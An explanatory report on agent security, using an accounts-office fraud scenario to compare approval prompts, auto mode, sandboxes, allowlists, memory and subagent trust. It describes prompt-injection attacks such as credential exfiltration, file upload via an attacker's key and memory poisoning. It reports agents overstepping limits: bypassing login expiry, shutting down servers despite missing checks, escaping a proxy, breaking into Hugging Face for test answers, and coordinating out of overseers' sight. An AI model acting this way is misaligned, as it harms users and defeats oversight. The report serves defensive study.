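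Many people turn approval prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them.

### Routine prompts use up attention

Approval prompts for low-stakes and high-stakes actions draw on the same clerk's attention. If the office agent asks before saving every draft, the clerk becomes less likely to notice a bad payment.

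Suppose a payment prompt arrives after 50 draft prompts and the clerk behaves like Anthropic's testers. The chance of catching a fraudulent payment falls from 17% to 5%. If 1 payment in 1,000 is bad and each bad one loses £11,200, the lost attention costs

$$(0.17 - 0.05) \times \frac{£11{,}200}{1{,}000} \approx £1.34$$

per payment, more than three times the £0.40 of the clerk's time that an approval costs in the earlier example. So even a prompt that takes a second to dismiss can be expensive.

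Routine work should take a limited amount of the approver's attention, preferably none, and code or a sandbox should contain its mistakes. Anthropic similarly added a sandbox to Claude Code, and permission prompts fell by 84%. It doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action, a second relied on review by a model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions than the first group. Its members chose "ask"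 for 114 of their 140 rules and then tended to approve the actions they were asked about. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

Yan warns that the three designs differed in several ways, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The study therefore doesn't refute the argument about attention, but it shows that cutting prompts isn't enough. Its figures also imply that the group approving every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, which suggests that people can do far better than 13.6%. The short session and prompts that described each action may have helped.

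Another option is to ask for approval once, for the whole job. In the plan mode described in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Claude Code shows its intended steps before it starts, and the user can edit or approve them together. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people engage with plans. The accounts office could combine this with Jing's digest. At ten o'clock, before any other prompts, the clerk would approve one list of suppliers, account numbers and amounts, and the gate would then allow exactly those payments, once each.

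### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes replacing most approval prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the review. For anything else, a fast filter allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the model reviews the action again, reasoning at length before deciding. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. This prevents text in a malicious email from reaching the reviewer directly and stops the agent from justifying its actions to it.

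| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Ordinary tool calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared branches of code after a vague request to tidy up. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

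The second stage makes sense for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day, but not necessarily for payments. If the office agent makes two payments a day, the fast, strict filter alone would raise a false alarm about once every six days, which the clerk could easily check. An operator could use both stages for routine actions and only that filter for privileged ones. This suggestion is untested, and the error rates for payments might differ from those for code.

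Newer results look better, but they come from different tests, so they don't show how far the original 17% has fallen. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands shown to the paid testers, or 89%. On a set of synthetic attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped find weaknesses.

The tester experiment also shows that a tired person adds little as a second check. The testers blocked only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and missed 110.

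Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to injection.

Auto mode relies heavily on the user's words. In *Ajar* (2026), it allowed every call the researchers tried when the user's input contained the instruction to make it. A payment to an attacker's account will therefore look authorised if the clerk has typed in the account number. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

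### Showing effects instead of commands

A person or model can refuse a harmful action only if the prompt reveals the harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in common use. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine whether or not the script it runs is harmful.

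*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs the command in a sandbox, then gives the approver, a language model, a short report of what changed. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed it, but the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In another, a requested database update also dropped three tables. The reports showed both effects, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The median report was 0.9 KB, and the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without a report.

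A bank transfer can't be tried out and then undone, but ordinary code can show the clerk what would be unusual about it. The clerk can't judge much from "Pay stationery supplier £640". If the prompt had added that the supplier's account number had changed the day before, after two years without a change, the clerk would have had a reason to stop the original fraud.

### Permissions that last for one call

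A gate can also issue permission for each task instead of leaving the agent with standing access. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system in which the agent needs a signed token for every tool call. A policy engine issues the token, and a separate gateway checks it before the call reaches the tool. The example policy for sending money has these conditions:

- The stated purpose must be paying a bill or sending a payment.
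- The agent must already have permission to check the balance in the same session.
- The token expires after 30 seconds and works once.
- The recipient is a protected argument, so it can't come only from untrusted content.

The model supplies the purpose, so a hijacked model can supply a false one. The last condition does more to stop fraud, because an account number that appears only in an email would fail, while one that also appears in the clerk's request or a trusted payee list would pass. Whoever writes the policy has to decide which sources count as trusted.

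The table shows results on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of simulated attacks.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Loss in tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 5.9 points |

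The losses are smaller than those CaMeL's policies caused on banking tasks, but the comparison favors AgentCap because its designers wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks. An office doesn't know its future requests when it writes its policies. They also ran each test only once. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used arguments that the policy hadn't protected or text from fields it hadn't labelled. Others only needed the agent to write something, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

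AgentCap also keeps a trust score $t$ for each agent, which starts at 0.8 by default. A denied or abnormal call lowers it to $0.7t$, and a normal one raises it to $t + 0.01(1 - t)$. The example payment policy requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single denied call would lower the starting score to 0.56 and block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal calls in a row. One email that provoked a forbidden request could therefore delay the office's payments. The operator should set the payment threshold well below the starting score, or let the clerk restore the score.

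### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, so it reads untrusted logs and can shut down servers. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Mehta and Agarwal explain how their team redesigned the agent after several failures that involved no attacker. In one early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later use.

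The agent works with handles instead of real credentials. When a tool needs to log in, it receives a handle valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A proxy outside the agent's virtual machine checks the handle and adds the real credential to the outgoing request. If the accounts office used this design, a stolen handle for paying £640 to one supplier couldn't be used to pay anyone else.

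An agent with a handle can still make a bad decision. Microsoft told an agent that had permission to shut down a virtual machine to complete five safety checks first. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which this had been safe.

In production, the agent can now read without asking, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. This brings back the problem of too many prompts, so Microsoft is building a separate check that considers the operation, its target and whether the evidence is current, and lets low-risk changes proceed without approval. Under such a rule, the shutdown would have gone to a person because safety checks were missing.

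Microsoft has published no attack success rates or error rates for the agent, so its account is evidence of how such systems fail but not of how well this one works. It reports a recent gap, since closed, in which the system blocked an action through one tool but still allowed it through another route that skipped the check.

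## What sandboxes contain and what passes through them

A gate can stop a harmful action only if its rules cover it or its reviewing model flags it. In March 2026, researchers reported that an agent from the data company Snowflake had run malware after reading a poisoned project page. Willison explains that the agent had a list of commands it could run without approval, and the attack used one of them to start another program. He distrusts such lists and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do.

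A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses running code can reach. The same restrictions apply whether a harmful command comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model's own mistake. Anthropic points out that nothing inside a sandbox can send out a password that never entered it.

Anthropic also trains its models to resist injections, but an attacker can try more than once, and sending an accounts office 100 emails costs almost nothing. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time after one attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results.

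### Three designs from Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. The first is claude.ai, its chat service. When Claude runs code there, it does so on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated group of processes. A program called gVisor handles the container's requests to the operating system, so the code doesn't deal directly with the server's kernel. The files last for one session, and the code never runs on the user's computer. Anthropic's engineers therefore worried mostly about the familiar problem of protecting customers from one another and the company's systems from all of them.

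Claude Code runs on the user's computer and would be of little use without access to the computer's files and command line. Its sandbox uses operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and write inside the project folder, but by default they can't reach the network. A more privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can let a command run without the sandbox.

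Claude Cowork does general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to be able to judge a shell command. The first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. A hypervisor from Apple or Microsoft enforced the boundary. On the user's computer, the agent could see only a folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's settings. No program outside the virtual machine was allowed to exempt a command from these restrictions.

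| Design | What enforces the boundary | What stays reachable | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server container (claude.ai) | gVisor and Anthropic's server infrastructure | Temporary files for one session | Not the user, because Anthropic sets the limits |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Files to read, the project folder to write in, no network by default | The user, through a process outside the sandbox |
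| Virtual machine (Cowork, first version) | The hypervisor, plus controls inside the virtual machine | The selected folder, Claude's settings and approved network addresses | Nobody for a single command, but the user chooses the folder and can add connections to other services |

The clerk in the accounts office is closer to a Cowork user than to a programmer. Cowork can open a folder in three ways: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The office could make its archive of old invoices read-only and let the agent write only in a drafts folder. The software that enforces these limits has to follow any shortcut to its target before checking whether access is allowed, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

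Isolation also makes an agent harder to supervise. Business customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor Cowork, and it was because the virtual machine hid the agent. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that the logs do not replace live monitoring.

### Why the agent loop left the virtual machine

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine, so the agent can still answer if the virtual machine crashes.

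Anthropic says the change had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. This is a fair argument for the code, but the scaffold now runs outside the virtual machine. This layout suggests that a fault in the scaffold could now affect the real computer instead of a simulated one, and that more of the scaffold belongs to the trusted computing base because it controls what is sent to the virtual machine.

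Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine updated. Some also needed a database on the user's own computer. They now run on that computer like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to permit. If the office's payment tool were a local server, the virtual machine would not limit payments.

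In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released sandboxes with a similar layout for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The agent stays outside and sends its code to the sandbox, where an optional proxy lets the code contact only listed web addresses.

### Project settings and a deceived employee

A sandbox has to be in place before anything untrusted runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that broke this rule. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder, but in these cases it processed material from the folder before asking. In the most direct case, a project's settings could include commands, so someone who opened a stranger's project just to review it could run those commands before agreeing to trust the folder.

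Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user accepts the folder. The flaw resembles the late fence in Dongol's catalogue, where the agent gives up a tool only after reading the email. But in Claude Code, the commands ran without the model deciding anything, so better training would not have helped.

A second failure came from a user who meant no harm. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

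All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often other prompts would work. Even for this prompt, the true success rate could be about 80%, which would still be far too high for an operator to rely on the model. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had pasted in the request. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

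Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the loss, either by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's default sandbox lets commands read files, so preventing the loss there would have depended on the sandbox's block on network access.

After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. The team then added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

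### What an allowlist entry grants

An office agent needs network access to read mail and make payments, so its operator has to write an allowlist of the addresses the agent may contact. An incident in Cowork showed that such a list can permit much more than its author intended.

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Someone outside the company showed that an attacker could exploit this with a malicious file in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, but the data got out because Cowork's network proxy checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist.

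Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function it can reach at that address. In symbols, let $A$ be the set of approved addresses, $F(d)$ the functions available at address $d$, and $K$ the set of keys that the code inside the sandbox can use, including any that an attacker has supplied. A filter that checks only the address permits

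$$G = \{(d, f, k) : d \in A,\ f \in F(d),\ k \in K\}$$

If an address offers 20 functions and the code has both the user's key and an attacker's key, a single entry permits 40 combinations of function and key, even if the agent needs only two or three.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy that accepts only the key issued to that virtual machine. In the example, this removes the 20 combinations that use the attacker's key. The code can still upload files, but only to the user's own account.

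The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This placement could be a weakness, because an attacker who took full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. That is an inference, but Anthropic describes a similar division in Cowork's original design, where two of the six main isolation mechanisms would survive such a takeover and the virtual machine's own kernel enforces the other four.

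OpenAI had a comparable problem with the sandboxed web pages that ChatGPT can display. Willison describes an attack, found by the firm Parameter Labs, that could have exposed users' private data. The page could load code from a short list of sites. One step of the attack used YouTube, which was on the list and had a service that could return code written by the attacker. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

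An allowlist entry can also come to permit more over time. Anthropic warns that a remote tool's behaviour can change at any point after a user approves it. The owner of an approved address could add a function, and the office's allowlist would already permit it.

For the accounts office, the obvious entry is the bank's address. If the bank lets customers make payments and register new payees at the same address, the entry permits both. The operator also needs a gate to check the function being called and its arguments.

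### Files and websites outside the sandbox

An agent confined to a sandbox can still affect systems outside it through the files it writes. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes a July 2026 report by Pillar Security that trusted programs outside the sandbox had acted on files that coding agents wrote inside it. In the accounts office, the nightly payee import could cause a similar problem even if the agent were confined to the shared folder.

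An agent with web access can also misuse sites it has permission to visit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes four kinds of incident on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the ones it reported in July and September.

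In the July cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes their internet access to a third party's error in configuring the test environment. It blames the incidents partly on operational security and partly on the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration was as critical as the software that enforced the boundary, as it is on an aircraft computer.

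### Green's assessment and the case for better sandboxes

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discusses a more serious incident at OpenAI and considers whether better sandboxes would solve the problem. By his account, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems were permitted to reach the outside only through a proxy for downloading software packages. By late May they had found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and reached the internet. They later broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. They also used the proxy as a message board to divide up the work. An OpenAI team saw one of the posts in May, but the company acted only in July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy.

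Many security specialists concluded that OpenAI needed better infrastructure. In their view, engineers already know how to build sandboxes that work, and AI companies have neglected to do it. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that even a freely available model from 2025 could have broken out with the right scaffold, and that the escape surprised only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sound. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to give models the right goals, tend to reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent will find a way out of any sandbox.

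Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position closer to that of the security specialists. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. But they don't think control is a solved problem, and they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

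Green agrees that the companies have contained their agents badly. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of what good containment could achieve. The security firm Trail of Bits ran a more informative test on virtual machines. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the firm's finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough" to contain a model with strong hacking skills, in this case GPT 5.6-Cyber.

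Trail of Bits was testing whether a model built for hacking could escape, while Anthropic was reporting on products in ordinary use up to May 2026. Their results seem to conflict because they describe different threats. In Anthropic's experience, the standard hypervisors and containers held, and the software Anthropic had written around them failed. An accounts office with an ordinary agent is closer to Anthropic's situation, but models are improving quickly, and the same boundaries may not hold against later ones.

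Green's next argument would apply even to a sandbox that no agent could escape. A useful agent needs information to enter and leave its sandbox. Green compares this to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, where visitors and packages come and go. The walls force all the traffic through the gate, so the prison's security depends on inspecting it. Agents produce too much traffic for people to read, so Green expects other models to inspect it. These "warden" models would probably be cheaper and less capable than the agents they guard, but the operator would have to trust them, so sandboxing leads back to the problem of building a trustworthy model.

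Green offers one piece of evidence that wardens can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a model to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Green advises treating such evidence cautiously.

The argument about wardens is convincing for free text, such as emails and web pages, but weaker for narrow channels, such as typed payment requests, which ordinary code can check without a model. Brooker (2026) similarly recommends a deterministic "box" outside the agent that limits which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. This box includes a gate as well as a sandbox. An operator who can describe the permitted traffic exactly needs a warden much less, but a research agent that reads arbitrary web pages can't work within such limits.

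Green is most worried about obedient agents. During the OpenAI incident, one agent had judged an attack on Hugging Face to be clearly unethical, but it changed course when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents in separate sandboxes also found they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green fears that personal agents could spread a worm the same way through email or shared documents, even if each agent stayed in its sandbox and used only its normal permissions.

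Green's example of a carefully designed target is Muse, Meta's personal agent. It runs in a container that holds no credentials the model can read. Classifiers outside the container evaluate its actions, and a deterministic program makes the final decision. Green still expects a worm to hit it eventually. He knows of no such worm outside the laboratory, but OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating injections.

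### One sandbox around two tasks

The stationery fraud would work inside any sandbox that lets the office agent do its job. Suppose the agent runs in a virtual machine that can contact only the mail server and the bank. The attacker's email arrives through the mail server. The model then changes the supplier's account number and submits the payment to the bank. The agent never tries to reach a forbidden file or address, so the sandbox has nothing to block.

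The virtual machine would help against other attacks. If the email led the agent to run a program that deleted every file it could find, the damage would not extend beyond the shared folder. If the email led the agent to send the supplier contracts to an unknown server, the allowlist would block the connection. But AI Village's *Agents Are Powertools* notes that a sandbox protects the user's computer, not an email account the user handed over to the agent. The virtual machine would not protect the bank account either.

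The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) makes a related distinction between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, an agent has permission to call a gym's booking service, but the permission doesn't specify whose reservations the agent can change.

The boundary between an agent and the computer it runs on is quite different from the boundary between two tasks in the same agent. The table compares them using the four isolation tests from the avionics work. The placements are inferences, and the middle column describes a virtual machine like Cowork's.

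| Test | Agent and computer | Mail and payments in one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does something check every access? | Yes for code inside, but not for tools that run on the computer itself | No, because nothing checks whether an email has influenced a payment |
| Is the enforcer out of reach? | Usually, unless the agent can break out | There is no enforcer |
| Have the designers listed every channel? | Partly: the folders and addresses, but not every function at an address or every program that later reads the files | No, because the shared context connects each task to every later one |
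| Can one part exhaust another's resources? | Not if the sandbox has fixed limits on memory and processor time | Yes, because both tasks draw on the same limits |

The last row depends on the product. Willison looked at Monty, a sandbox for a subset of Python, and reports that its limits on memory and running time appear to work. Such limits would stop a runaway program from freezing the clerk's computer, but a single limit for the whole agent wouldn't reserve any memory or running time for payments.

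A stronger sandbox would improve only the middle column. Replacing a container with a virtual machine, or a virtual machine with a separate computer, makes it harder for the agent to damage its surroundings, but the planted email and the payment decision would still be in the same context. Similarly, if an aircraft computer ran its control and maintenance software in one partition, the kernel couldn't protect either from the other.

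To separate the tasks, the office would have to put a boundary between them. A mail agent could run in one sandbox with access to the mail server but not the bank. A payment agent could run in another with access to the bank and a read-only copy of the payee list, but not to mail. Ordinary code outside both sandboxes would carry payment requests from the mail agent to the payment agent in a fixed format and check each one. This is the two-model design with an operating-system boundary around each model, so a hijacked mail agent couldn't reach the bank even by running its own code.

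It would keep that design's drawbacks, including lost context and false values in correctly formatted requests. The office would also have to make sure the two sandboxes shared no storage, such as the package cache OpenAI's agents had in common.

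## Memory, credentials and resources that separated tasks still share

Even if the accounts office runs its mail agent and its payment agent in separate sandboxes, it could still connect them by accident by letting both use the same stored notes, login, token allowance or model. Pirch and colleagues tested how well four popular assistants keep such resources separate. They compare an agent to an operating system, in which the model is an untrusted user, the scaffold is the kernel and the context is the computer's memory. An operating system has to protect other users no matter what one user does, so a scaffold should protect other tasks even when an attacker controls the model.

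### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

The team ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, mostly with default settings. The attacker could send the assistant messages or supply a malicious skill, a package of instructions, and sometimes programs, that extends what an assistant can do. Each assistant ran in its own virtual machine, which the team reset to the same clean state before every attack. A monitor in the operating system recorded file and network activity. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

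The table shows how many attacks succeeded with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. It leaves out attacks on features that an assistant doesn't have.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
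| Protection of the computer and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside contact | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Two attacks succeeded against all four assistants: reading another user's private data, and sending unauthorised messages to outsiders.

OpenClaw was the only one of the four that ran without a sandbox. Against the other three, attacks on the computer and its settings succeeded in 2 of 15 cases, but attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory succeeded in 11 of 13. The sandboxes mostly protected the computer and did little to separate one part of the agent's work from another.

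A stronger model protected some assistants more than others. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 5, but those on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. The team did little to adapt its attacks to the new model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. In the one IronClaw attack that GPT-5.5 stopped, the model still retrieved another user's secret, then showed the attacker a redacted version. The scaffold let the model access the secret, and only the model's decision to redact it prevented a leak.

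### One context and one level of privilege

Each of the four assistants shares one context between tasks and lacks separate privilege levels. The model's requests, the tools, the stored memory and the file access all operate at the same level, so nothing more privileged enforces the rules between them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that a fault in any component of such a scaffold can therefore expose everything the agent can reach. This makes the whole scaffold part of the trusted computing base. The researchers collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code, and they describe one kind of fault in which the scaffold runs a skill's setup code before it checks permissions, so even a correct check comes too late.

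Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a scoped context, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory. The context would hold only the data the call needs, with explicit channels for input and output. For a payment, it might hold the clerk's request, the payee list, the agreed quote and the invoice fields, but it would leave out the email about delivery times. The team did not build or test this design, and it would lose useful context, as quarantined models do.

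### Memory as a delayed channel

Many agents save notes from one session and load them in later ones. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this with two functions. Let $\tau_t$ be the record of session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request and $M_t$ the stored memory after the session. Then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $U$ updates the memory at the end of a session and $\rho$ picks out the entries $c_t$ that the model receives at the start of the next one. Each session begins with a fresh context, but $c_t$ can contain text from any earlier session.

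In their example, an email falsely says that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference may leak every later invoice too, even after the email has left its context.

The team tested five memory systems on sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted one text in a tool result in the first session and did nothing further. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna. A second model had tuned each text by trial and error to suit the memory system.

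| Memory system | Obeyed in the first session | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later task affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

In all five systems, the agent was more likely to obey the tuned text in a later task than in the session where it first read the text. A clerk who checked only the session with the suspicious email would often find nothing wrong. Untuned texts, by contrast, had their strongest effect in the first session.

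When sequences mixed different kinds of work, the planted text in four of the five systems sometimes took effect during a task in a different area from the one it was written for, though less often than in its own area. This is the most important result for the office because it means a routine session can influence a privileged one days later, even if the two never share a context.

The attack affected fewer later tasks, between 0% and 5.3%, when the memory already held about 50 harmless sessions. With Memora, however, 45% of runs still had at least one affected task.

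Deleting the original note may not remove the planted content, because an agent that acts on a planted text also records what it did, which creates new notes with the same content. With A-MEM and the tuned texts, 63% of the later sessions that loaded planted material loaded at least one such copy.

Other tests found that false notes are easy to plant. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, got assistants to store made-up facts about the user in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5, although a stored note does no harm until the agent acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks on two agents succeeded about 50% of the time on average, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't solve the problem. Anthropic says planted text can also persist in instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, all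 of which an agent may reload each time it starts.

### Notes that lose their source

A stored note can be more dangerous than the email it came from, because it may no longer show who made the claim. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this provenance loss. For example, "An unknown sender says the stationery supplier has changed banks" might be stored as "The stationery supplier has changed banks", which reads as if the office has confirmed it.

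*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that, even without an attacker, ordinary summaries and memory steps often drop the warning that a claim is unverified, and that models reviewing risky actions then approve more of them. Instructing the reviewing models to reject unverified claims didn't reliably help, because some ignored the instruction and others began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, so that rewriting the text can't remove it.

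*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a stricter design, with computer-checked proofs. The scaffold labels each item by the channel it arrived on, never by its wording. A summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted, and so does a claim repeated in ten such emails. An untrusted item can authorise an important action only if several independent trusted parties support it or the user approves that particular action.

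A label recording how far the source is trusted has to stay with the text wherever it goes. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an attacker sent false information through a tool the agent trusted. The attack always succeeded when the information inherited the tool's trust level, and never when it kept the trust level of its original source. But keeping the original level also made the agent discount honest corrections from low-trust sources. In tests with conflicting information, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average.

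The office should accept that drawback for bank details, since a clerk ought to confirm a change of account by phone anyway, but probably not for delivery dates. The simplest arrangement is to give the payment agent its own memory, which the mail agent can't write to, and to let only the clerk add notes about suppliers' accounts.

### Reports from subagents

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its job. If a subagent reads an email and reports back, its report deserves no more trust than the email. Anthropic warns that the main agent may still trust the report more because it came from "us". A subagent meant to contain an attack could then make the attack more persuasive.

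Some evidence suggests that models respond to the apparent source of a text. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction in a project's documentation file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instruction in another location. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model it tested ran a harmful command when another agent asked it to.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how a main agent chooses between conflicting reports. Each of the 1,890 tasks had four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the main agent still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average across 16 combinations of model and scaffold, with a range of 48% to 100%. Such contradictions were uncommon, and the researchers recorded this failure in only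 760 of 27,826 runs.

Consulting more subagents didn't solve the problem. When the main agent had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Swapping the labels that showed which subagents belonged to the main agent's own model family nearly tripled how often that agent obtained the risky answer. Of three defences, hiding those labels helped most consistently.

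A scaffold can keep track of trust instead of leaving it to the model. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), messages between agents keep the labels of the data they came from, and a subagent can receive only permissions that its parent has. If the mail agent passes a supplier's new account number to the payment agent, the number still carries the email's label. Zhang found no unauthorised effects or wrongful refusals in tests, but the tests were small. The system also doesn't stop untrusted text from changing what an agent tries to do.

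### The confused deputy

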